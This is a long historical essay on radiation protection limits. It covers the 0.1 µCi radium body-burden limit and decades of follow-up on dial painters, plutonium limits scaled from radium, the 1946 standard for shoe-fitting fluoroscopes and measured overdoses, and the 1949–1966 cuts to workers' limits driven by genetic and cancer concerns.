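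The data did not require a factor of ten rather than five or 20. According to Coursey, who relies on later accounts by Evans and others, the members chose it by asking whether they would be comfortable if their own wives and daughters carried that much radium. All nine agreed that they would. The published handbook omitted this test and presented the limit as a technical recommendation. The test amounted to a judgement about acceptable risk, which the members made by imagining themselves in the position of the workers' families.

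The limit was stricter than the factor of ten suggests. The 27 people had mostly carried radium for 20 years or more, and they had lost most of it by the time anyone measured them. In 1955 W. P. Norris and colleagues worked out the rate of loss from psychiatric patients whom an Illinois hospital had injected with radium in the early 1930s:

fraction still in the body after t days = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

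By this formula, about 9 per cent of the radium remains after a month, 2.5 per cent after a year and 0.5 per cent after 20 years. A person with 1 µCi left after 20 years would have carried about 17 µCi one month after a brief exposure and nearly 5 µCi after one year. The committee related harm to the radium left in the body years after exposure, but applied its limit to a worker's burden at any time. Rowland estimates that this added a further safety factor of ten to a hundred.

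### What half a century of follow-up found

MIT and then Argonne National Laboratory traced and measured radium cases until the government ended the programme in 1993. An early result showed that the committee had overestimated the burden at which harm begins. Hasterlik (1962), in *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, gave Congress results for 264 people. None of the 161 with less than 0.1 µCi had cancer, but three of the 62 with 0.1 to 1 µCi did, as did 14 of the 41 with more. The lowest burden in anyone with cancer was 0.45 µCi, which is within the range where the committee had seen seven healthy people. Toohey, in *The Saga of the Radium Dial Painters*, still explains the limit by saying that nobody with less than 1 µCi showed any health effects, which Hasterlik's cases contradict.

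In a later case, the residue was even smaller. A man who had drunk radium water every day between the ages of about six and eight developed mastoid cancer 52 years afterwards, when his body held only about 0.03 µCi, a third of the limit. His growing bones had shed much of the radium, so his burden as a boy must have been far higher. The case would count against the limit if the committee had meant that having 0.1 µCi left decades after exposure was safe, but it does not contradict the limit as a ceiling that a worker should never exceed.

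For this reason later researchers preferred to compare people by intake, meaning all the radium that ever entered the blood, which they calculated back from the amount left. Toohey gives these figures for 759 women who entered the dial industry before 1930:

| Radium intake, µCi | Women | Bone tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 644 | 0 | 0% |
| 100–249 | 27 | 2 | 7% |
| 250–499 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
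| 500–999 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 1,000–2,499 | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| 2,500 or more | 16 | 4 | 25% |

The share probably falls in the last row because women with the largest intakes died of other radiation damage before a tumour could develop. By 1990 Argonne had 2,383 measured cases of all kinds, with 64 bone sarcomas, none of them among the 2,101 people with the lowest intakes. Another 32 cases, a few of which overlap with the bone sarcomas, had cancers of the sinuses or mastoid, which are caused by radon trapped in the skull's air spaces. The lowest intake with such a cancer was 78 µCi, excluding the man who drank radium water as a boy, whose intake researchers could not establish.

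These figures are incomplete because most people were included only if they lived long enough to be measured. Among 1,235 women in the early workforce, the 759 with measurements had 39 per cent fewer deaths from other causes than expected, and the 476 without measurements had 76 per cent more. The unmeasured women included 27 who died with radium tumours. Nobody knows their intakes, and if even one or two were small, the zero in the first row would be wrong.

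A limit on radium in bone also did not cover every possible harm. Rowland and colleagues studied 1,261 painters who had no bone or head cancer, and found 26 deaths from breast cancer where they expected 16. The cause is uncertain, but candidates include radium in the body and gamma rays from the pots of paint on each woman's desk. The researchers found no excess of leukaemia, although many had expected radium next to the marrow to cause it. Apart from those who died of the known radium cancers, the women in the main survival study lived as long as other American women of their age.

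Researchers found no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the dial industry after 1925. The limit came 16 years later, so it was not the main cause. Rowland attributes the fall in intakes to the end of lip-pointing. The limit helped mainly during the war, when employers could have painters' breath tested for radon and intakes did not rise again, even though many new painters joined the industry.

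### The dispute over a threshold

Evans concluded from the many exposed people who stayed healthy that radium had a threshold. He proposed that tumours took longer to appear at lower burdens, so that below some "practical threshold" a person would die of something else first. In 1974 he reported no tumours among 503 people whose skeletons had received less than 1,000 rad, and a rate of 28 per cent above that dose. The woman with the lowest intake of any sarcoma patient, 100 µCi, also had the longest delay, 63 years, which supports his proposal.

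Gofman and Tamplin (1969), in *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, told a Senate subcommittee that the absence of cancers at low burdens proved nothing. They worked at a government laboratory in California and combined Evans's cases with Hasterlik's. Their reasoning was as follows:

1. Among people with 1 to 10 µCi left in the body, about a third had cancer. That is roughly 6.3 cancers per 100 people for each microcurie.
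2. If the risk falls in a straight line, the 182 people with 0.01 to 0.1 µCi should have had 182 × 0.063 × 0.055 = 0.63 cancers, where 0.055 µCi is the middle of the range.
3. With 0.63 expected, the chance of seeing none is at least 37 in 100. The usual formula makes it 53.

They were right that data on so few people could not rule out a straight line. Their line also fits reasonably well in the next range up, where it predicts about three cancers among 94 people and doctors found six. It fails in the top range, where it predicts more cancers than there were people. Evans later tested a similar model of theirs against the data they had selected and found that chance would produce a fit that poor less than once in 200 million times.

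The relation between radium dose and cancer risk looks different depending on how dose is measured. When Rowland compared bone sarcomas with total radium intake instead of the amount left in the body, the risk rose roughly with the cube of the intake, so halving the intake cut the risk to about a ninth. A curve with a threshold at 79 µCi also fitted the data, and he judged a threshold "as good as any other" hypothesis. The radium cases strongly suggest that small intakes carry less risk than a straight line from high intakes would imply, but they are not enough to tell a very small risk from none.

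For dial painters, the practical difference was small. By Evans's estimate, a burden that starts at 0.1 µCi falls to about 0.005 µCi. Even on Gofman and Tamplin's line, that gives a cancer risk of about 3 in 10,000. A worker who kept taking in radium and stayed at the limit for a whole career would have a higher risk, though probably less than 6 in 1,000. Gofman and Tamplin were more worried by Evans's remark that the limit would be satisfactory for large populations. Their line predicts about 300 cancers among a million people who start with 0.1 µCi.

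The radium physician William Looney argued in *Science* in 1958 for a lower limit, but 0.1 µCi remained the standard until regulators replaced body burdens with limits on yearly intake. Over the same decades the ICRP cut its X-ray limit for workers to a tenth of the 1934 figure. The radium committee had better evidence than Mutscheller because it had measured the burdens of injured people as well as healthy ones, and most of them had carried radium long enough for slow harm to appear. It still misjudged where harm began, but it had left a wide enough margin that the limit was still below that level.

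### From radium to plutonium

The American atomic bomb project needed a limit for plutonium, which also lodges in bone and emits alpha particles, before anyone had been injured by it. In 1944 the project started from the radium limit and asked how much plutonium would deliver energy to the body at the same rate. Toohey gives the alpha energy as about 12 million electronvolts for each radium atom that decays in the body, including the products that stay there, and 5 million for plutonium. The calculation is then

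0.1 µCi × 12/5 = 0.24 µCi

The project adopted 5 micrograms, or 0.3 µCi.

This assumed that equal energy does equal harm wherever it lands in the bone, but animal experiments soon showed that the location matters. Radium spreads through the bone mineral, where much of its energy goes into inert material, whereas plutonium stays on the bone surfaces, next to living cells. Toohey estimated that this makes plutonium's energy about five times as damaging. In 1945 the project cut the limit to one-fifth of its previous value, or 0.06 µCi. Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, halved that to 0.03 µCi. After the war the ICRP settled on 0.04 µCi.

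The plutonium limit therefore fell tenfold in about a year, without any injured workers to prompt it. Evans later set out the general method, which needs only one substance with a human record:

plutonium's toxicity in people / radium's toxicity in people = plutonium's toxicity in dogs / radium's toxicity in dogs

Evans and colleagues found in 1944 that rats needed 150 times as much radium per unit of body weight as people to develop the same chronic symptoms. A radium limit scaled from rats by weight would therefore have been far too high. Using a ratio avoids this error because it assumes only that the relative toxicity of the two substances is the same in both species.

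Researchers could not check the result closely against human evidence. In 1945 and 1946 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with 0.1 to 5.9 µCi of plutonium to learn how fast the body excretes it, and later examinations found no sign of harm from it. But the doctors had chosen patients they did not expect to live long, and only four were known to be alive in 1975. One of several dozen Los Alamos workers who had taken in plutonium, mostly through wounds, developed a bone sarcoma. This cancer is rare enough to make the case suspicious, but a single case cannot show whether the limit was too high.

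## Shoe-fitting fluoroscopes and the standard that certified them

In 1946, a year after the bomb project cut its plutonium limit, the American Standards Association (ASA) set a limit on the radiation dose that shoe shops could deliver each time they X-rayed a customer's feet. The ASA was a private body that wrote voluntary standards for industry.

A shoe-fitting fluoroscope was a wooden cabinet about four feet tall with an X-ray tube in its base. The customer stood with both feet in a slot above the tube, and a fluorescent screen showed the bones inside the outline of the shoes. Three eyepieces let the customer, a parent and the clerk look at the same time. The tube ran at 50 kilovolts and 3 to 8 milliamperes, with only a millimetre of aluminium between it and the feet, according to ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*. Clerks could set the timer on most models to between about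 5 and 45 seconds, and usually chose 20.

Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, had built a similar device during the First World War to examine soldiers' feet without removing their boots. He showed a version for shops at a shoe retailers' convention in 1920, and rivals in Milwaukee and England soon sold their own. ORAU cites estimates that by the early 1950s American shops had about 10,000 machines, British shops 3,000 and Canadian shops 1,000.

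### What the shops bought

In his patent application, Lowe promised that a merchant could "positively assure" customers that they need never wear ill-fitting shoes. The trade press seldom promised as much. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *X-Ray Shoe Fitting Machine* reports that articles for retailers stressed that the machine could support a salesman's advice and steer people to more expensive shoes. O. C. Hartridge, founder of the English manufacturer the Pedoscope Company, wrote in 1937 that it impressed customers with the reliability of the service. Smithsonian magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids* quotes him as saying that if customers still insisted on the wrong shoes, the machine "puts the onus on them".

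Children were the best customers, because they outgrew their shoes and enjoyed seeing their own bones. The Adrian, a leading American model, came with installation directions to face it towards the ladies' and children's departments, where sales were heaviest. Salespeople often recommended an X-ray every year or even every quarter, according to The Henry Ford's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope* (2025), and Adrian's manual included an unverified claim that 75 per cent of people wore shoes that were too small.

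There is little evidence that the X-rays improved the fit. The screen showed the foot only from above, and a clerk could feel for the toes through the leather. A 1952 editorial in *Pediatrics*, quoted in Healio's *The shoe-fitting fluoroscope* (2008), said that salesmen interviewed in one study regarded the machine as a sales promotion device. The historians Jacalyn Duffin and Charles Hayter studied trade papers, government reports and retailers' testimony and likewise concluded that it was "an elaborate form of advertising", aimed especially at mothers who felt pressure to raise children scientifically. A physics textbook's blog quotes the phrase in *Baring the Sole* (2018), a post named after their article.

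### A certificate in 1925

The argument about safety began long before the ASA's standard. In 1925 Christina Jordan, the wife of a British radiologist, wrote to *The Times* about the X-rays shop assistants were receiving. She wrote that a scientist killed by radiation became a martyr to science, but a "martyr to commerce" stood "on a different footing". *When x-rays were all the rage, a trip to the shoe store* (Marsh, 2020) describes the two replies the newspaper printed.

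One came from Charles Baber, a London shoe retailer who had used a machine since 1921 and saw no harm to himself or his staff. Mutscheller published his tolerance dose in 1925 on similar grounds, and Baber's four years of use revealed just as little about cancer. The other came from the manufacturer, whose representative wrote that the National Physical Laboratory had tested and certified the machine, which "should be conclusive evidence that there is no danger whatever" to assistants or users. No official body had yet adopted a dose limit, so although the laboratory could have checked the machine's shielding, it had no accepted figure for a safe dose to the feet or any other part of the body.

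### What the 1946 standard allowed

The ASA set two numbers, which ORAU describes as a "safe standard or tolerance dose". The feet were to receive no more than 2 R in a five-second exposure, and a child was to have no more than 12 such exposures in a year. The yearly allowance was therefore

12 exposures × 2 R = 24 R

Marsh gives the ASA's 1946 limit as 0.1 R a day, which was the existing American limit for workers. The daily limit probably applied to staff and the 2 R limit to customers' feet. If so, a child's feet could receive in a year as much as a radiation worker could receive in 240 working days. Experts already accepted higher doses to the extremities, such as 5 R a day for the fingers of people who handled radium, but those people were adults whose bones had stopped growing.

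A dose of about 300 R can disturb the growth of a child's foot. A child who received the full 24 R allowed each year from the age of three would reach 288 R by 15. Small doses spread over years probably do less damage than a single large dose, so the limit left some margin against stunted growth, if shops kept to it.

The usual setting of the timer made that difficult. A machine exactly at the standard delivered 0.4 R a second, so a 20-second look gave

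0.4 R a second × 20 seconds = 8 R

Three 20-second viewings gave a child all the radiation exposure allowed for a year, and a child who tried on three pairs of shoes could have all three viewings in one afternoon. Twelve viewings of that length would have given 96 R.

### What the surveys found

Health officials and researchers started to measure the machines in the late 1940s, after shops had used them for more than 25 years. Their results for the dose to the feet, converted here to the standard's five seconds and the usual 20, were as follows:

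| Measurements | As reported | R in 5 seconds | R in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA standard, 1946 | 2 R in 5 seconds | 2 | 8 |
| Detroit, 1948 | 16 to 75 R a minute | 1.3 to 6.3 | 5 to 25 |
| Late 1940s, summarised by Moeller | 7 to 14 R in 20 seconds | 1.8 to 3.5 | 7 to 14 |
| Williams, 1949 | 0.5 to 5.8 R a second | 2.5 to 29 | 10 to 116 |

Accounts of the Detroit survey of 43 machines differ. Marsh and ORAU give 16 to 75 R a minute as the range for the whole survey, while The Henry Ford says that just over 20 per cent of the machines fell within that range. Charles Williams of the Harvard School of Public Health measured 12 machines in operation, and all of them exceeded the standard's limit of 2 R in five seconds. Three 20-second exposures on the strongest would have given a child 348 R, more than enough to threaten growth, and five would have given close to the 600 R that reddens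 skin.

The health physicist Dade Moeller later wrote that more than 60 per cent of the machines inspected in those years exceeded the ASA's figure. Some popular accounts make the excess look far larger by comparing the beam with 0.3 R a week, the limit from around 1950. The ASA's standard is the fairer comparison, because the 0.3 R limit was for a worker's whole body and the feet could tolerate more.

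### Radiation outside the slot

As ORAU describes it, the standard limited only the dose to the feet. X-rays also scattered up the legs and leaked through the cabinet. Moeller's summary puts the dose to the customer's pelvis at 30 to 170 mrem (0.3 to 1.7 mSv). At the upper end, a single fitting exposed the pelvis to more than 1 mSv, the yearly whole-body limit the ICRP now recommends for members of the public.

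H. Bavley reported in 1950 that the radiation nine inches from the sides of the cabinets averaged 60 milliroentgens (mR) an hour and reached 175. It averaged 114 five feet in front, and Williams found more than 100 at ten feet. The installation directions suggested placing the machine in the centre of the shop, so people who were not being X-rayed could easily stand within that distance.

These rates applied only while the tube was on. An assistant who ran the machine 20 times a day for 20 seconds each time was exposed for under seven minutes in total, and at Bavley's highest reading would have received about 19 mR. The American limit for workers was then 100 mR a day. Monitoring of sales staff found an average of about 7 mR a week at pelvis height and a maximum of 95. Most assistants were therefore well within the limit of the time, although the most exposed would have received about 50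 mSv in a year, which is the current American annual limit for a nuclear worker. Few shop assistants probably had the blood counts and test films that the 1936 handbook prescribed for hospital staff.

Clerks' hands were at greater risk because many clerks reached into the beam to squeeze the shoe during a fitting. If a clerk did this for one second at each of 10 to 20 fittings a day, on a machine that just met the standard, the hand would have received roughly 4 to 8 R a day, about as much as radium handlers were allowed on their fingers. A longer squeeze or a stronger machine would have raised the dose far above that.

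### Compliance as a selling point

Manufacturers used the standards in their advertising. An advertisement from the late 1940s described the new Adrian "Special" as "built in full compliance with American Standards Association requirements" and mentioned a seal of commendation from *Parents' Magazine*. A radio script called the seal "a symbol of safety and quality". Both addressed parents worried about their children's feet, and neither mentioned a radiation dose.

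In 1948, New York State adopted requirements similar to the ASA's, and other states and cities began to follow. The manufacturers feared having to meet different rules in each place, so they asked the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, an association of public health officials, to recommend a uniform standard. It did so in 1950, and the manufacturers could then advertise that they met its standards too. In the early 1950s, the association nevertheless joined other bodies in warning against continued use of the machines.

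The claim of compliance may well have been true of a new machine, but parents could not rely on it for the one in the shop, where staff sometimes moved the shielding to sharpen the image or replaced it carelessly. Manufacturers also could not certify how long the clerk left the tube on or how many pairs a child tried. The limit of 12 exposures a year was weaker still, since no shop knew how often a child had used the machines in other shops.

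Britain later repeated the rule as a warning. From 1958 the Home Office required a notice on every machine saying that more than 12 exposures a year would be unwise. National Museums Scotland notes that nobody had an official way to record exposures, so the limit "was never really enforced". Twelve exposures also gave a smaller dose in Britain than in America, because British machines gave off roughly a tenth as much radiation.

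### What is known of the harm

The clearest injuries were to people in the trade. A saleswoman who had used a machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis of the hands. Bavley reported that a shoe model had been burned so badly that surgeons amputated her leg. In 1957 the *British Medical Journal* described chronic dermatitis in a shop assistant, possibly the same saleswoman. Untrained use of fluoroscopes had caused worse injuries elsewhere. According to The Henry Ford, 57 workers at a California shipyard suffered mutilating injuries between 1941 and 1943 from a fluoroscope in the company's first-aid station.

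There were some reports of customers injured by shoe-fitting fluoroscopes, although ORAU and the European Society of Radiology's *Shoe Salesmen + X-rays = ‘Pedoscope’* say there were none. Los Angeles health officers said in 1950 that the machines had caused abnormal bone growth in children, but the surviving accounts give no details of cases. Doctors have since published a few cases of cancer that the machines may have caused. *Basalzellkarzinom am Fuß* (Oster-Schmidt, Altmeyer and Stücker, 2002) describes a 72-year-old woman who remembered regular X-ray fittings and had a skin cancer on the edge of her foot, a very rare site.

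*Squamous Cell Carcinoma (SCC) and Chronic Radiation Dermatitis Associated with Childhood Ionizing* (Yue, Lombardi et al., 2021) describes a stronger case. The patient, aged 78, had used the machine almost daily at 13 and 14 in a shop owned by a friend's family. Skin cancers and ulcers began to appear on both feet some 40 years later. Her sun-sensitive skin could by itself explain a skin cancer, but the damage stopped abruptly at the ankles, as one would expect if X-rays from below had caused it. Her exposure was also unusually high. At 8 R per use, 300 uses in a year would have given her feet 2,400 R, a hundred times the ASA's allowance.

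Such a patient is weak evidence about the ordinary customer, and no study can provide better evidence, because shops kept no records of whom they had X-rayed. Researchers could trace dial painters decades later and still measure the radium in their bones, but X-rays leave no residue in a foot to measure. Even perfect records might not have revealed an increase in cancer. If a million children each received 1 mSv to the whole body, the Oxford group's estimate implies about 100 extra cancers, or perhaps 200 if children are twice as sensitive, while the ordinary total would vary by about 500 through chance alone. The lack of reported injuries therefore shows only that few customers suffered burns.

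### From restriction to abandonment

The influential warnings came in September 1949, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed Williams's measurements alongside an article by Louis Hempelmann, also of Harvard. Hempelmann warned that uncontrolled use could interfere with the development of children's feet and damage skin and bone marrow. In 1950 Carl Braestrup, the senior physicist for New York City's hospitals, warned publicly that the machines might cause burns and leukaemia.

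The first restrictions let shops keep the machines. Milwaukee, where the largest American manufacturer was based, regulated their operation and location from November 1950. The District of Columbia required a licensed physiotherapist to operate them, and Massachusetts later required a licensed physician. Few shoe shops would pay a doctor to operate the machine, so requiring one was close to a ban. In 1957 Pennsylvania became the first state to ban the machines outright.

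Retailers resisted. Shop owners in Los Angeles said they kept the machines because parents demanded them, and others in the trade argued that badly fitting shoes did more harm than the X-rays. A small radiation risk might be worth taking to prevent deformed feet, but only if the machines improved the fit, and the trade's own salesmen doubted that they did.

Accounts disagree over how quickly the machines disappeared and why. The Wisconsin Historical Society counts 34 states with bans by 1960, while Healio counts 33 by 1970, which matches Marsh's figure of 17 states that still allowed them that year. Smithsonian magazine puts their disappearance in the mid-1960s. ORAU credits the decline to regulation and pressure from insurance companies. The Wisconsin Historical Society thinks regulation mattered less than the machines' loss of appeal, because by then they were more likely to put off informed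 customers. In *Baring the Sole*, Duffin and Hayter (2000) likewise link the public's shift from trust to fear with changing attitudes to radiation in general. Commercial motives probably explain much of the decline, since shops had little reason to keep a device that frightened the customers it was meant to attract.

This happened without any authority having to find a safer dose. In 1958 Britain's Medical Research Council hoped that shops would abandon the X-rays "except when prescribed for orthopaedic reasons". An X-ray ordered by a doctor could deliver the same dose to the same foot, so the exception shows that the council objected to shoe fittings because customers got nothing in return for the exposure. The ICRP later made the requirement that an exposure bring a benefit into a formal principle, called justification. Radium dials had stayed in use after a federal report raised a similar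 challenge in 1929, and the armed forces later needed them, so the radium committee had to decide how much exposure the painters could accept.

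## The post-war cuts and the end of the safe dose, 1949 to 1966

The bodies that set limits for radiation workers were losing confidence in their figures while American shoe shops were still buying fluoroscopes. They cut the whole-body limit in 1949–50 and again in 1958, to an average of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year. In 1966 the ICRP assumed that every dose carries some risk.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, had given them little reason to expect this. It applied the American limit of 0.1 R a day to its workers, according to *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*. *Maximum Permissible Dose*, a US Army training text, estimates that the project did more biological experiments on radiation in two or three years than scientists had done in the previous two or three decades. The results essentially upheld both the daily limit and the radium limit of 1941.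 Such experiments could show whether a given dose made animals anaemic or infertile, but they were much less suited to finding rare harms, because an injury that affects one animal in ten thousand is unlikely to appear in a group of a few hundred.

But the project's research also included experiments at the University of Rochester, where the geneticist Curt Stern and his colleagues irradiated fruit flies to find out whether small doses cause mutations. Other geneticists later cited most of their results as evidence that any dose, however small, can cause mutations.

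### Why the limit fell to 0.3 R a week

In 1946 the remaining members of the pre-war American committee met again, enlarged the group and set up seven specialised committees. By 1949 they had settled on a new limit for workers of 0.3 R a week, or about 15 R a year. American, British and Canadian experts who met that year at Chalk River, Ontario, recommended the same figure for the bone marrow and twice as much for the skin. The ICRP adopted 0.3 R a week in London in July 1950.

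The recorded reasons for the cut conflict. According to the Army text, there was no new evidence of injury at the old limit. The committee cut it because far more people would soon be exposed, to more kinds of radiation, and because employers could meet a limit half as high at reasonable cost. The ICRP was more worried about the old limit of 1 R a week, which it wrote seemed "very close to the probable threshold for adverse effects" in the National Bureau of Standards' *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1951). It cited observations of people and animals in general terms but no particular study. The ICRP may therefore have reread old evidence more cautiously, in which case the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

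By citing the growing number of workers as a reason to cut the limit, the Americans had in effect stopped treating it as a dose that everyone could tolerate. If nobody suffers harm below a threshold, doses below it are as safe for a million people as for a hundred. The number of workers matters only if each exposed person runs a small risk, or if people differ in sensitivity, so that a larger workforce will include some with unusually low thresholds.

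The ICRP also pointed out that workers were now exposed to more high-energy radiation. This radiation penetrates further than the weak X-rays of the 1930s, so the same reading at the skin means a larger dose to the marrow, which the ICRP considered the most vulnerable tissue. The commission estimated that 0.5 R of penetrating radiation at the surface delivers about 0.3 R to the marrow, which it assumed lies 5 cm deep. Part of the cut therefore only compensated for the shift to more penetrating radiation.

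The cut was also smaller than it appears, because the new limit of 0.3 R a week was measured in air. The ICRP allowed 0.5 R a week at the surface of the body. If its old limit of 1 R a week was a surface dose, as the text implies, the commission halved the limit. The usual conversion, from 500 to 150 mSv a year, makes the cut look more than threefold.

### A permissible dose that workers should avoid

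The ICRP's list of possible harms had grown since 1928, when it did not mention cancer, to include leukaemia, malignant tumours, cataract, a shorter life and genetic effects. The commission judged that the risk involved in its new limits was small compared with the other hazards of life. In the same sentence it strongly recommended "that every effort be made" to reduce all exposures "to the lowest possible level".

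These two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile. An employer who took 0.3 R a week as acceptable had no obvious reason to spend money on going lower, while one who tried to keep exposure as low as possible had no clear place to stop short of zero. The commission explained that the evidence was unsatisfactory and that some effects of radiation are irreversible and cumulative. But a weekly limit does not cap the total dose. A worker exposed at the limit would receive 15 R in one year and 600 R in 40 years without ever exceeding it.

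Some of the detailed advice still reflected the older idea of a safe dose. The ICRP recommended that hospitals use temporary staff for unskilled radium work and employ each of them for no more than six months, which would keep each person's total dose below a threshold. But if harm is proportional to dose, rotating staff only spreads the same expected harm over more people.

The Americans delayed publishing their report until 1954 so that scientists and engineers could try it out first. That year they formally replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose". They accepted that any exposure might carry some risk, so a limit had to rest partly on a judgement of risks and benefits. They also recommended a tenth of the workers' limit for people exposed outside work, partly because children and foetuses are more sensitive.

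### The genetic argument

Hermann Muller, a geneticist on the American committee, had the strongest case against a safe dose. In 1927 he reported that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, work that won him the Nobel Prize in 1946. In his Nobel lecture he said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold".

His argument concerns inherited mutations. Radiation can alter a gene in a sperm or egg cell, or in the cells that produce them, and the altered gene then copies itself as faithfully as the original. Most mutations with a detectable effect are harmful, but a normal gene from the other parent usually masks much of the harm, which may appear only generations later. Geneticists of the time believed that a mutated gene, unlike skin, does not recover between small doses, so the genetic risk to a child depended on the total dose its parents had received before its conception,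 and a weekly rate could not be safe in this sense.

Fallout from nuclear tests brought the argument to the public. According to Hansard (1956), the record of Parliament, the British MP Edith Summerskill had called for an international scientific conference on the long-term effects of the explosions, and the prime minister responded by announcing an inquiry by the Medical Research Council. The US National Academy of Sciences set up a parallel study with a genetics panel. Muller was on the panel, as was Gioacchino Failla, who had helped set both the American X-ray limit and the radium limit. Both inquiries reported in June 1956.

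The panel expressed the risk as a doubling dose, the amount of radiation that would cause as many mutations as arise naturally. It thought the figure was probably between 30 and 80 R. According to Hansard (1958), the Medical Research Council gave the same range but could not rule out a value outside it. Neither group could measure the dose in people. The American panel relied on fruit flies, early results from mice and what it called biological judgement, so the two groups probably agreed partly because they shared data.

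About 2 per cent of American babies had a defect of simple genetic origin. The panel expected a doubling dose, repeated in every generation, eventually to double that share, with about a tenth of the increase appearing in the first generation. Its worked figures fit a doubling dose of 40 R:

extra cases in the first generation = births × 0.02 × (dose in R / 40) × 0.1

For a single couple the change is slight. If both parents received 40 R, the chance of such a defect in their child would rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent, so the British committee saw no reason for an individual to be alarmed by such doses. But if everyone in a country received only 1 R, the formula gives 5,000 extra cases among the next 100 million births. The panel warned that several thousand such children could go unnoticed in a large population, while 100 cases among the children of 10,000 heavily exposed people would be noticed.

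It then compared the sources of exposure:

| Source | Average dose to the reproductive organs over 30 years, R |
|---|---|
| Natural background | 4.3 |
| Medical X-rays | about 3 |
| Fallout, if tests continued at the recent rate | 0.1 (range 0.02 to 0.5) |
| Panel's ceiling for all man-made sources | 10 |

Fallout had prompted the inquiry, but Americans were receiving perhaps 30 times as much radiation from medical X-rays. Fallout could be called trivial by that comparison, but a dose of 0.1 R would still mean about 500 extra affected children in the first generation and eventually 5,000 in each generation, if the tests went on indefinitely.

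The panel recommended that the population receive no more than 10 R on average from man-made sources by age 30, and that no individual receive more than 50 R by age 30 or more than another 50 R between 30 and 40. It called the 10 R reasonable, "not harmless, mind you", and urged people to stay as far below it as they could. The geneticists said that others would have to decide how much weight to give the competing considerations of money, defence and medicine.

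### The 1958 formula and the first public limits

In 1958 the ICRP and NCRP replaced the weekly limit with a lifetime allowance that grew with age:

D = 5(N − 18)

Here D is the largest total dose in rem that a worker may have received by age N. At age 40, that is 5 × 22 = 110 rem. Someone who worked at the limit from 18 to 65 would receive 235 rem, compared with about 700 under the limit of 0.3 R a week. The formula was close to the panel's advice for individuals, since it allowed 60 rem by age 30 and 110 by age 40, where the panel had suggested 50 and 100.

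The cut could be much smaller in any one year. Smith, in *The International Commission on Radiological Protection*, notes that a worker could receive up to 3 rem in 13 weeks, or 12 rem in a year. A man who started radiation work at 40 with no earlier exposure had an allowance of 110 rem and gained 5 more each year, so he could receive 12 rem a year until he was 55, only a fifth less than the old limit of about 15. The arrangement made sense for limiting genetic harm, because a man of that age would probably have few more children, but it did less to protect him from cancer.

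The same concern led to limits for the public. The ICRP set 0.5 rem a year for members of the public and 1.5 rem for people who worked near radiation but not with it. In its first report, reissued by the EPA (2015), the US Federal Radiation Council traced the new interest in low doses to the wider use of radiation and to fears for future generations. In 1960 it set a limit of 0.5 rem a year for any individual and an average of 0.17 rem a year for a population.

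The lower average makes most sense as a limit on genetic damage to the population. Over 30 years, 0.17 rem a year adds up to about 5 rem, half the panel's ceiling. Medical X-rays, which the council's guidance did not cover, added about 3 rem, for a total of about 8. A few people could exceed the average without increasing the genetic risk to the population, provided that others received less.

### The survivors and their children

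In the early 1950s, some evidence seemed to show genetic harm in people. Researchers in Hiroshima and Nagasaki compared the numbers of boys and girls born to survivors of the bombs. A boy gets his only X chromosome from his mother. If radiation caused a lethal mutation on it, he has no second copy to mask the damage and will probably die before birth. Exposed mothers should therefore have fewer sons. An early analysis found an apparent change in the sex ratio, which added to the pressure for lower limits.

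The change did not hold up in later analyses, and by 1961 specialists generally accepted that studies of the survivors had overestimated the genetic risk. Researchers in the early studies had also had to guess at the parents' doses. *Mortality in the Children of Atomic Bomb Survivors and Controls* describes how they used hair loss, small bleeds under the skin, distance from the explosion and any shielding.

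The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, a Japanese-American institute, has since followed about 75,000 of the survivors' children. Up to 2009, children whose parents had received higher doses did not have higher death rates from cancer or other diseases. A 2021 reanalysis of births from 1948 to 1954 found somewhat more malformations and early deaths at higher parental doses, but most of these increases could have been due to chance, and hardship in the ruined cities may have contributed.

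Radiation could still cause inherited mutations in humans, as it does in mice, because the expected effect is hard to detect in results like these. Suppose that 30,000 children had parents who each received 25 R. About 600 would have a genetic defect anyway, and the panel's figures predict about 38 more. The 600 would typically vary by about 24 in either direction by chance, so even a careful study could miss the difference.

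The estimated risk has nevertheless fallen. In *The Comparative Radiation Genetics of Humans and Mice*, Neel and Lewis estimated a doubling dose from the human data and compared it with the mouse results. Later estimates of the doubling dose are generally 100 R or more, above the range that the panel and the British committee thought most likely. Experiments on mice also showed that a slow exposure causes fewer mutations than a fast one of the same total dose, contrary to the panel's view that only the total matters.

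The survivors themselves had higher rates of leukaemia within a few years of the bombings, and an excess of solid tumours appeared later. Studies of heavily irradiated patients also found extra cancers, and American radiologists had been dying of leukaemia more often than other doctors. By the early 1960s cancer was replacing inherited damage as the main reason for keeping doses low.

The committees had therefore cut the workers' limit partly for a reason that later weakened, and the risk of cancer then justified the cut. This was not pure luck, because they had listed leukaemia and tumours among the dangers in 1950. But they did not calculate the 5 rem limit from cancer rates. If they had waited until they could, workers would probably have spent another decade under a limit three times as high.

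### Did the genetics panel mislead its readers?

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has argued for years that the panel deliberately misrepresented the research when it made its case against a threshold, and that it did so to advance an ideology. He thinks the panel's work should be evaluated for scientific misconduct. Calabrese supports hormesis, the theory that small doses of a harmful agent can be beneficial.

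Part of his case concerns the wartime fruit fly experiments. Warren Spencer, in Stern's group, gave flies brief exposures of 25 to 4,000 R and found that mutations rose in a straight line with dose. Ernst Caspari then gave flies 2.5 R a day for 21 days and found no clear increase, which suggested a threshold. Muller received Caspari's manuscript in November 1946 and told Stern that the result was very important and needed repeating. A month later, he denied in his Nobel lecture that any threshold was possible. Stern had a student repeat the experiment three times. In two of the runs, the unexposed flies had suspiciously few mutations, and in the third, the exposed flies had more than a straight line predicts. Stern and the student still published all the experiments together in 1949 as support for a straight line.

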